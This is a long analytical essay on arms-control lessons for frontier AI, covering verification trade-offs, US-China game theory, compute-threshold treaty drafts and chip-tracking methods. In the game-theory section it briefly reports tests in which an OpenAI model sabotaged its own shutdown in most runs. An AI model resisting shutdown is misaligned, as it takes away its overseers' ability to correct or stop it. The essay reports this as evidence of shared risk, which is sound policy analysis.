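Of the five technologies in the bottom right of the table, the "dead zone", only biotechnology became the subject of an arms control agreement, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. Satellites moved into this zone after the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit when satellites had few uses and American intelligence could tell the military ones apart. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, and during one of them the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

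The same two governments agreed on the INF Treaty during the last of those rounds, so bad relations cannot be the whole reason. Nuclear technology also supports the theory. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but states let inspectors in because a visit reveals little about their armed forces.

The weakest part of the dataset is its treatment of chemicals. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as niche military tools with related civilian technologies used throughout the economy. Yet they class chemical technology as niche, because of its narrow military role, and put modern biotechnology in the dead zone. Grading the two alike might put chemicals in the dead zone too, which would make the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its compulsory inspections, a large exception to the rule.

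The study's 29 cases do not include AI, but it predicts that AI will fall in the dead zone, because any sign of military purpose would probably be hidden in the software and AI is likely to spread through nearly everything that armies and companies do. The study also rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, but leaves them out of the dataset because they are not weapons. Including them would have overstated the support for the theory, since states have had little reason to limit such goods anyway.

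For technologies in the dead zone, they suggest regulating use instead of possession. They acknowledge that, as with ENMOD, nobody can respond until the damage is done.

### Scores from a two-day sprint

Two short studies from Uppsala University quantify the historical record. Both came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, where about 60 people worked with the university's arms control data, so their results are best treated as preliminary.

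Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, provisions on national technical means (a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites), and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover. The researchers chose the weights themselves and gave the most to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. Their online tool lets readers try other weights.

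| Agreement | Score |
| --- | --- |
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons score 13.97 points higher on average than treaties on low-risk ones. States seem to check dangerous weapons more closely, but the scores vary widely. START I and the Biological Weapons Convention both cover weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, yet their scores are almost 40 points apart.

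Some of the scores look odd, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, scores below the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it gives observers from its consultative parties free access to every station at any time and the Convention provides no access at all.

Wan and colleagues think the top agreements scored well because of political symmetry, meaning that both sides had the same reasons and the same ability to demand checks. This explanation fits the three treaties between Washington and Moscow but not the Iran deal, under which inspectors visited only Iran, which received sanctions relief in return.

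The second study, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, examined who carries out inspections under 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of cases. International institutions supply the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of multilateral cases, compared with 4.9 per cent of bilateral ones. Mutual inspections would be hard to organise among 190 states.

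Institutional inspectors might also ease the trade-off between transparency and security. In principle, a neutral body could look at everything and report only whether the state was complying. Coe and Vaynman mention this option but warn that the inspected state must believe that its enemy has not infiltrated the body, which is difficult to expect after what happened in Iraq. In the data, all ten clauses against interfering with satellites and other national monitoring tools are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on deliberate concealment.

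### Would the United States and China restrain themselves?

A common argument is that great powers have given up a powerful military technology only when they had a substitute. The treaties described so far mostly fit this pattern. The United States renounced germ weapons in 1969 while it held a large nuclear arsenal, and the INF parties kept their longer-range missiles and their missiles launched from aircraft and submarines. No obvious substitute exists for the most capable AI. The leading country could create one by sharing some of its civilian advances in return for restraint on the most dangerous systems, but it would then be helping its rival catch up.

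In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any treaty restricting AI. They argue that China would sign one and cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey it. They add that a general slowdown would help China catch up, since it is behind in AI models and chips. They also argue that verification would fail because the same model can write both legal briefs and phishing campaigns, which leaves inspectors nothing to count. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and skilled staff.

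Their point about the legal brief is a sound objection to rules about use, but their wider argument is less consistent. They say that computing power cannot be inspected or capped, yet their own policy requires the American government to know where advanced chips go and who rents them. They admit that current controls leak badly, citing a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. If better enforcement could fix that, as they believe, some of the same methods could help verify a treaty.

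Their main historical example does not quite fit either. They note that Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty were known at the time and that nobody had the will to punish them, which is a failure of response and not of inspection. (The authors disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the article's middle section, which contains the argument about verification.)

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude the opposite, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. The two sides disagree on facts about China and on how each government should rank four possible outcomes. The table shows three rankings, from 4 (best for the state) to 1 (worst).

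| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Deadlock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| We race, they hold back | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| We hold back, they race | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Monitoring is most valuable here because it can remove the gain from cheating. In a stag hunt, each state wants to hold back as long as the other does, so it mainly needs reassurance. Babic and Wong (2026) think competition over AI resembles a stag hunt, in which the "stag" is the gains from trade and the avoidance of dangerous mistakes. In deadlock, a state prefers racing even to perfectly verified restraint, so inspections cannot help.

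Dodge and Hochberg expect the United States to stay ahead if both countries race and to lose its lead if both slow down. Their argument implies that the United States is better off if both race, a situation game theorists call deadlock. They would therefore have reason to reject a treaty even if they accepted every proposal for verifying it.

A danger that falls on both countries whoever causes it, such as losing control of an AI system, could make restraint rational. If we treat the rankings as points and each side loses 2 points when either races, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Racing alone is now worth 2 points, while mutual restraint is still worth 3. If a second racer takes another 2 points from each side, restraint is better whatever the rival does. Deadlock takes a larger shared loss, such as 3 points, to become a stag hunt.

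In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds a similar pattern in more detailed models. His single-round prisoner's dilemma ends in mutual sabotage. Repeated rounds, the option of a first strike and the prospect of decisive new weapons each make the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds cumulative shared risks, including misuse and AI systems with harmful aims.

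The main disagreement is therefore about how large the shared danger is and whether governments believe in it. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge the danger, describing tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. But they do not count the danger as a drawback of going faster. Martin and Kelly's conclusion depends on that drawback being large, unless the fear of later retaliation is enough to keep both sides honest. Nobody can measure the drawback yet, so game theory can show what follows from each assumption but not which assumption is true.

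The size of the American lead also matters. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a military technology race is, because both powers can then reach the new technology at about the same time and keep the present balance. A country sure of winning has less reason to stop. The terms matter more to the country behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, holds that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual agreement. Dodge and Hochberg would restrict China's supplies permanently, whereas Salib's threat works only if Washington is willing to drop it once China agrees.

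Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work without trust if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. This is close to Coe and Vaynman's lower limit, but it does not address their upper limit, on how much an inspection can reveal. A Chinese inspector checking that a training run in an American data centre stayed within the agreed limit might also learn how the company trains its models.

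For now, neither government is close to facing that choice. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, an opinion article on the September 2026 summit, describes the same trap at two levels, in which companies cannot slow down because of other companies, and countries cannot because of other countries. It identifies crisis communication as the most feasible area for cooperation. That is probably right, since a hotline doesn't require either side to show the other its laboratories.

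### Market access for middle powers

Countries with large markets but no leading AI developer cannot slow the race by restraining their own AI development, but they could agree to buy AI services only from companies whose home governments accept common limits and checks. The model is the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with states outside the treaty. A company that lost several large foreign markets would have a commercial reason to lobby its government to join.

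This would make racing alone less profitable, but it would do little to reduce the military value of winning, which worries Dodge and Hochberg most. It would also not cover models that a company or an army uses only internally. The European Union's AI Act has largely the same gap.

Middle powers also have less leverage over AI than the parties to the Montreal Protocol had over CFCs. A country that stayed outside the protocol lost most of its suppliers or customers, but a middle power that shuts out American AI loses a supplier it may not be able to replace, and the United States could retaliate by withholding chips. Losing one small market would hardly affect American AI companies, so this strategy depends on many countries acting together.

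## What a treaty on frontier AI could restrict

Rival governments will probably accept only a few inspections of their AI industries, so a treaty has to restrict something that a few inspections can check. Drafters could restrict the harm AI causes, its intended uses, the capabilities of a model, or the inputs used to make one.

A company might train a model that can find flaws in hospital software and write code to exploit them. According to Persuasion's essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The table shows how each kind of rule might deal with a model that can exploit hospital software.

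| What the treaty restricts | Example of a rule | When it applies | What an accuser must prove | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effects | No AI attack that stops a foreign hospital for a day or more | After the attack | The outage, the model's part in it and who was responsible | Shorter outages, and flaws found but not yet used |
| Purposes | No model developed or kept for attacking civilian networks | As soon as there is evidence of the purpose | That the model has no good peaceful justification | A defensive model that somebody later turns to attack |
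| Capabilities | No release of a model that exploits more than 30 of 100 test flaws | After training, once somebody tests the model | The score, and that the test was sound | Abilities that the test did not bring out |
| Inputs | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Before and during training | How much compute the run used | Small dangerous models, and new uses of old ones |

### Effects and purposes

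A rule about effects would work much like ENMOD's damage threshold. The rule in the table would not apply if an attacker shut 40 hospitals for six hours each, although the hospitals would lose 240 hours of work in total. Such a rule would be easy to sign because it would not restrict research or need inspectors until something went wrong. But a state could spend a year collecting security flaws in another country's hospital computer systems without breaking it.

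A treaty could adopt the general purpose criterion and ban any model that its owner cannot justify by a peaceful purpose. With germs, the types and quantities someone holds can reveal a hostile purpose. They would reveal less with AI, because a hospital's software supplier and an attacker would want the same model, and either would need only one copy.

The nearest equivalent to an unexplained tonne of anthrax might be a large stock of working exploits that the owner has never reported to the software's makers. Governments would be reluctant to ban such stocks because intelligence agencies hold them. The United States and Britain have published their procedures for deciding which flaws to keep secret.

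Talks on autonomous weapons have also made slow progress on rules about use. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026, and nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted a ban on using such weapons against people. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected. The forum requires every member's agreement, so the countries settled for two more years of work on proposals that may not be binding. Because this requirement explains much of the slow progress, the talks are weak evidence that a smaller group could not agree.

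Washington and Beijing have found it easier to agree on a rule about use when nobody has to verify compliance. In 2024 they affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The reported Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026 extends this principle to military decisions made with AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in an interview with VOA that commanders under pressure could start relying on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

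### Measured capabilities

A capability rule restricts a model based on test results, without requiring proof of intent or damage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a national law of this kind in June 2026. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), outside testers would examine models above a compute threshold. The government could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three.

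Amodei's longer outline of 30 November adds risk assessments before training. It also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. These are ideas for American law, but a treaty could oblige each party to pass similar laws.

Unreliable testing is the main weakness of a treaty that restricts models based on their test results. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent treaty proposals, found that the science of testing is immature. A small change in a test's wording can change a model's score considerably, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

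The review also describes an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model failing a capability test is stronger evidence than a model passing one. A model that cannot exploit even simple flaws is unlikely to be dangerous at hacking, but one that can may still be useless against a real hospital network with staff watching it. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would plainly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon, and working back to a practical test. The equivalent for hacking might be a trial in which novices attack a replica of a hospital's network, half of them with the model's help.

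The policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead put the burden on developers to give evidence that their model is safe. This rule would suit a model suspected of having some hacking ability, but a company could hardly show that a model built to find security flaws is unable to find them. The rule would amount to a ban on that model, unless the treaty let the company keep it and restrict who could use it.

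OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, companies would not cross the limits until researchers were better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The formula is:

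perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. If a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity would be 4, as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

A company cannot get round a perplexity limit with a more efficient training method, as it could with a compute limit. Perplexity also falls fairly predictably as developers add compute, so a company could plan to stop in time. But perplexity is a poor measure of hacking ability. Developers teach much of that skill in a later stage of training, which may not improve the model's predictions of ordinary text. A company could also appear to be within the limit by leaving the relevant kind of text out of its training data. Pachocki did not give a number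 for the limit or a starting date.

### Compute limits in the draft treaties

Most treaty drafts restrict training compute. An early one, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a cap of 10²¹ FLOP, enough to train a model with one billion weights on about 170 billion tokens. OpenAI had already used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3, released in 2020.

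Later proposals set higher thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list 10²³ FLOP in a draft by Tolga Bilge, 10²⁴ in a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10²⁵ from the campaign group PauseAI. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to work above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban all work above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The highest of the four starting thresholds is 10,000 times the lowest, so researchers do not agree on where the danger begins. Government rules have been looser. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶.

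One of the most detailed drafts is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The treaty would create an international agency to enforce the limits below. The drafters stress that the numbers are guesses.

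| Activity | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The party reports it in advance, hands over all training code and gives supervised access to the data |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the agency's council grants an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possible exemptions |
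| Cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | The party declares it and the agency monitors it |

Companies were already training models above the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded the threshold in mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using those whose weights are public.

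The hospital-hacking model would therefore be illegal if a company trained it from scratch with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever the company meant to do with it. If the company took a published model and trained it on hacking with 5 × 10²² FLOP, it would have to follow the reporting procedure. With 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, it would not have to tell anyone. It could also write clever instructions for the published model and connect it to other software, which involves no training.

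The chip limit supports the training limits by making an illegal run on unmonitored chips too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed they would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP, 73 days to reach 10²³ and two years to reach 10²⁴. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, they would need 18 days, six months and five years. Five years is a serious obstacle, but a patient group with about $500,000 worth of chips could wait six months and break the limit on further training without owning a cluster that the agency monitors.

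The draft also has to define superintelligence, which it is meant to prevent. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* defined it as AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains. The newer draft defines it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody can safely test for. It therefore presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser has to prove only the amount of compute.

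Members of a closely related agreement, published by MIRI's researchers, would also act against countries that do not join. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes sanctions and, if other methods fail, narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. ENMOD, by contrast, does not protect non-members. Because MIRI's agreement allows military operations, a mistaken estimate of training compute could start a war.

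The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose is milder. It would use a compute threshold to decide which developers need close oversight. Auditors would then examine the model, the company's information security and its governance. Based on these audits, an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The hacking model's capabilities would thus be tested before anyone stopped it. This approach is less likely to stop harmless models, but the decision to pause depends on the immature tests that the same review describes.

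### How a compute threshold ages

Training methods improve, so a given amount of compute produces a better model every year. If C₀ is the compute that a model needed originally and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the compute needed to match that model after t years is:

C = C₀ / gᵗ

The table applies this to a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The last two columns show how long it would be before a developer could match that model with a training run small enough to avoid the draft's ban, and with one small enough not to require reporting.

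| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 15 months | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP | 10 months | 2.5 years |

If efficiency improves 16-fold each year, then in two and a half years a small firm could train the hospital-hacking model without telling anybody. At the slowest rate, it would take more than six years.

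Nobody knows exactly how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The first row is close to this estimate, the second is just above its range and the third is far above it. But the estimate is based on how well models predict text, not how well they hack, and it does not cover newer methods such as training small models on the answers of large ones. The faster rates allow for the possibility that these methods have sped up the decline.

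The danger from a given capability also changes over time. If hospitals use the model to fix their software, an equally capable model two years later may find much less to exploit. This helps only where somebody installs the fixes, and it would not apply to most biological risks.

To slow the ageing of the compute limit, *Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It restricts research that would make AI development more efficient. It also covers methods for training on widely available hardware, kinds of AI beyond machine learning, and advances in making AI chips. If this slowed efficiency gains to 1.5 times a year, it would take 5.7 years before a model that now needs 10²⁵ FLOP could be trained within the 10²⁴ limit. The drawback is that the article would ban work on ideas, by university mathematicians as well as AI companies.

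Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think MIRI's version of a treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but accept that new development methods could weaken it. They also say the political will does not yet exist.

### Who may change the threshold

The parties would have to revise a compute limit every eight months to keep it within a factor of two of its intended strength if efficiency tripled each year, and every three months if efficiency grew 16-fold a year. How quickly they could revise it depends on where the treaty sets the limit.

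| Where the number is | Closest model | Time a change takes | Efficiency gain meanwhile, at 3, 6 and 16 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the treaty's main text | Chemical Weapons Convention | A conference and ratification, perhaps two years | 9, 36 and 256 times |
| In an annex | The convention's schedules of chemicals | About 14 months, if states use every deadline in full | 3.6, 8 and 25 times |
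| In a limit that the parties can adjust by vote | Montreal Protocol | Six months after formal notice | 1.7, 2.4 and 4 times |
| In the hands of a technical body | The If Anyone Builds It draft | Immediate in urgent cases | Almost none |

Miotti and Wasil wanted the parties to review their cap at least once a year in Geneva. That might be enough at the slowest rate but not at the others. Heim and Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. It is hard to imagine a diplomatic conference doing so that often.

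Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site, the agency's director-general could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats on the 15-member council but no veto. Ten members would make a quorum, so if only ten attended and all voted, six votes could lower the threshold worldwide.

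That is fast enough to keep up with any of the three rates, but the United States and China seem unlikely to let six other governments decide what their companies may train. As a compromise, the treaty could set a range, such as 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and let the technical body move the limit within it. Governments would then know before signing how far the limit could move. The drafters suggest different procedures for different definitions, depending on how much each definition matters and how quickly technology could make it outdated.

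The limit may also need to rise one day. One objection in the comments on *New report*, a LessWrong post about MIRI's agreement, is that the agreement has no plan for ending the restrictions. A commenter replies that the governing body could relax the rules once developers produced credible evidence of safety. That seems workable in principle, but a body whose staff and budget depend on the restrictions may be slow to find the evidence credible.

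### Framework conventions and security exemptions

Governments that cannot agree on a numerical limit could start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves specific limits to later protocols. For ozone, the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states mainly to research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on CFCs two years later.

In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a framework convention for AI that sets thresholds by risk instead of compute. Above a "tolerable" level of risk, only an international joint laboratory could develop a model, and above an "unacceptable" level nobody could until adequate safeguards existed. These thresholds wouldn't become outdated as training gets more efficient, because a model that matches another's capabilities with less compute is just as risky. But somebody would still have to decide whether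 a model that can hack hospitals is tolerable, and its owner's government would probably say it is.

A piece in UN Today is more sceptical, arguing that a comprehensive treaty is unrealistic and verification close to impossible. It suggests that common thresholds and risk categories among the major powers are more realistic. States could adopt these under a framework convention, although the ozone precedent may make that approach look easier than it would be for AI. In the ozone case, states moved from general duties to limits within two years partly because they needed to agree on only a few chemicals.

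The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI exempts most of what a security treaty would have to cover. Under Article 3, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. An intelligence agency using the hacking model abroad could claim the national security exemption, and the company still developing the model would mostly be outside the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, applies mainly to armies and protects their secrets through managed access.

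### The burden on harmless work

A limit on inputs applies even to people who mean no harm and whose models could cause none. The If Anyone Builds It draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a cluster the agency would monitor. A national weather service would therefore have to declare its machine, update a register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. If a chip broke, the service would have to treat it as working until the agency certified its destruction.

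Medical researchers could face a complete ban. ESM3, a protein-design model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just over the limit. The council could exempt such work by a two-thirds vote, or ten of its 15 members, and the draft mentions medical technology and self-driving vehicles as possible cases. Whether a protein model is harmless is debatable, so the council might not approve an exemption.

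Developers of smaller models would have less to fear, but the agency could still block their training runs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would in practice need a licence, although the drafters describe them as requiring reports but not approval. The agency could refuse a run if it did not get enough access to the data. Thirty days of silence would count as approval, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked, subject to appeal. A start-up with three months of money left might not survive the process.

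Supporters of input limits reply that every other kind of rule also has drawbacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to rules about use (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) supports this reply, since such a rule could require every hospital that scans its own software to explain why. This is a good reply for the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, because few organisations can afford such runs. It is weaker for the reporting band and the 16-chip limit, which affect many more people.

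The MIRI researchers acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead, but they consider a race to superintelligence worse. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is close, or that it would be so dangerous, will find these sacrifices far too great.

A treaty could also reduce the burden by restricting chips instead of the people who use them. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that, for perhaps ten years, manufacturers stop making chips capable of training frontier models and make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that people could go on using today's AI. Weather services and hospitals would keep their AI tools,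 but so would the attackers. Inference-only chips would still run the hospital-hacking model unless manufacturers set them up to accept only approved models, which Holliday says is possible.

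## How limits on frontier AI could be verified

A modest rule would let countries train models of any size but require them to declare every training run above a set amount of compute and allow the other parties to monitor it. Daley examines such an agreement between the United States and China in War on the Rocks. Each government would get only warning of the other's progress, which is less than a cap would provide, but both could keep developing AI. The threshold could be, for example, 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required reports.

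The UN scientific advisers' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that data centres are easier to watch than data or algorithms, and that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the inspectors' job into four questions.

- Did the declared computation happen as described?
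- Did it obey the rules?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Does anybody have undeclared chips?

A government that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden sites, the government will build a hidden site, and the system will have a 20 per cent chance of catching it.

### Locating the chips

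*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking AI chips instead of data centres. Most data centres contain no AI chips, and some run classified government networks that foreign inspectors will not be allowed to see.

The low-tech method is a registry. Owners report how many AI chips they have and where, and inspectors visit to check a random sample. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check n of them, the chance that they notice is

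1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 registered chips and its operator has secretly moved 1,000 of them. Inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has moved only 290, inspectors must check about 1,030 to have the same chance, which is still manageable.

This method shows that registered chips are where their owner says they are. It exposes the location and size of each site, which Baker and colleagues consider much less sensitive than what the chips are doing. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry in less than a year if they wanted to. But when Scher and Thiergart wrote, millions of chips were already in use without a central record.

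New chips are easier to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) add that three companies make the special memory these chips need and one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They expect that tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre would be technically sufficient today. Their analysis leaves out the political obstacles, which are considerable because the parties would have to halt production at any factory they could not track.

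A more advanced method has the chip report its own location. Servers in known places send it a message and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away, because no signal travels faster than light. A host might prefer this method to a visit because it reveals only a rough position.

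The weak point is the secret digital key the chip uses to sign its reply. Anyone who extracts the key can put it in another device, leave that device near the server and move the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could protect their keys from a major government, and estimate that a secure version would take two to four years.

### Declaring the data centres

Once the parties know where the chips are, each operator declares what it uses them for. Under the example rule, it would have to describe any run above 10²⁶ FLOP before starting it. Baker and colleagues would also have it record the code, data and resulting weights, and store them so that inspectors can test but not copy them.

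Inspectors then need to know that the chips stay in place between visits. Scher and Thiergart propose guarded exits of the kind used under START, and cameras inside the building pointed at the chips to show that nobody adds, removes or rewires any. The inspectors would probably install their own cameras. These measures would show that the hardware has not changed, but would not show what it is computing. They would reveal a little about how the site works, though managed access could limit this. The guarded exits would take less than two years to arrange, and most of the equipment is already standard in commercial data centres.

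The treaty must also set the size below which a site is exempt from these checks. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for several months. Scher and Thiergart worry that inspectors may have to monitor sites with hundreds or low thousands of chips, because an operator can link several such sites for one training run.

### Confirming what the chips computed

Chips do simple arithmetic both when training a new model and when answering customers' questions, so inspectors need other evidence to tell the two uses apart. The table lists the main methods, with the development times that Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024.

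| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | Feasibility and time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating random parts of the declared work | The declared training really took place | Code, data and weights, inside a secure cluster | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Adding up chip time, using power meters and other sensors | No large amount of computing is unaccounted for | When and how hard the chips work | Medium, under a year |
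| Matching power use to a recorded pattern | The chips are still doing approved work | Code, during the first recording | High, under 2 years |
| Slow connections between small groups of chips | The groups are not joined in one large run | Very little | High, under a year |
| Secure devices attached to the chips | Data passing between chips matches the declaration | Data traffic, and perhaps the key to decrypt it | Medium, 2–5 years |
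| Security features built into new chips | Which code and data produced a model | In principle, only a signed certificate | 2–5 years |

So that inspectors can repeat parts of a training run, the developer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in between. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from the earlier snapshot and check whether it produces the later one. If 5 per cent of the intervals are false, repeating 59 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. In a run with 1,000 intervals, that takes about 6 per cent of the original compute.

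The snapshots contain the weights, which are the developer's most valuable secret. Baker and colleagues suggest checking them on a small cluster inside two layers of security. The inspectors would supply and control the computers, while the host would control the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. The only output would be a short verdict. Baker and colleagues list building such a cluster as work still to be done.

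Repeating the work that a developer declares can confirm that work, but not that the developer declared everything. To check for undeclared work, inspectors have to account for the rest of the chips' time. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the top speed of an Nvidia H100, 50,000 chips can perform 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of this, the remaining 5 per cent is 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is far too little for an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but more than eight times the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in the If Anyone Builds It draft. To rule out a run at that threshold, inspectors would have to account for 99.4 per cent of the chips' capacity.

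Such precision looks out of reach for now. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a developer may honestly declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A developer that wanted to cheat could hide other work in the difference, or disguise training as ordinary use. In an illustration by Scher and Thiergart, training keeps chips 40 per cent busy and ordinary use 20 per cent, so slowing training to match would double the time it takes, a delay that a government might well accept.

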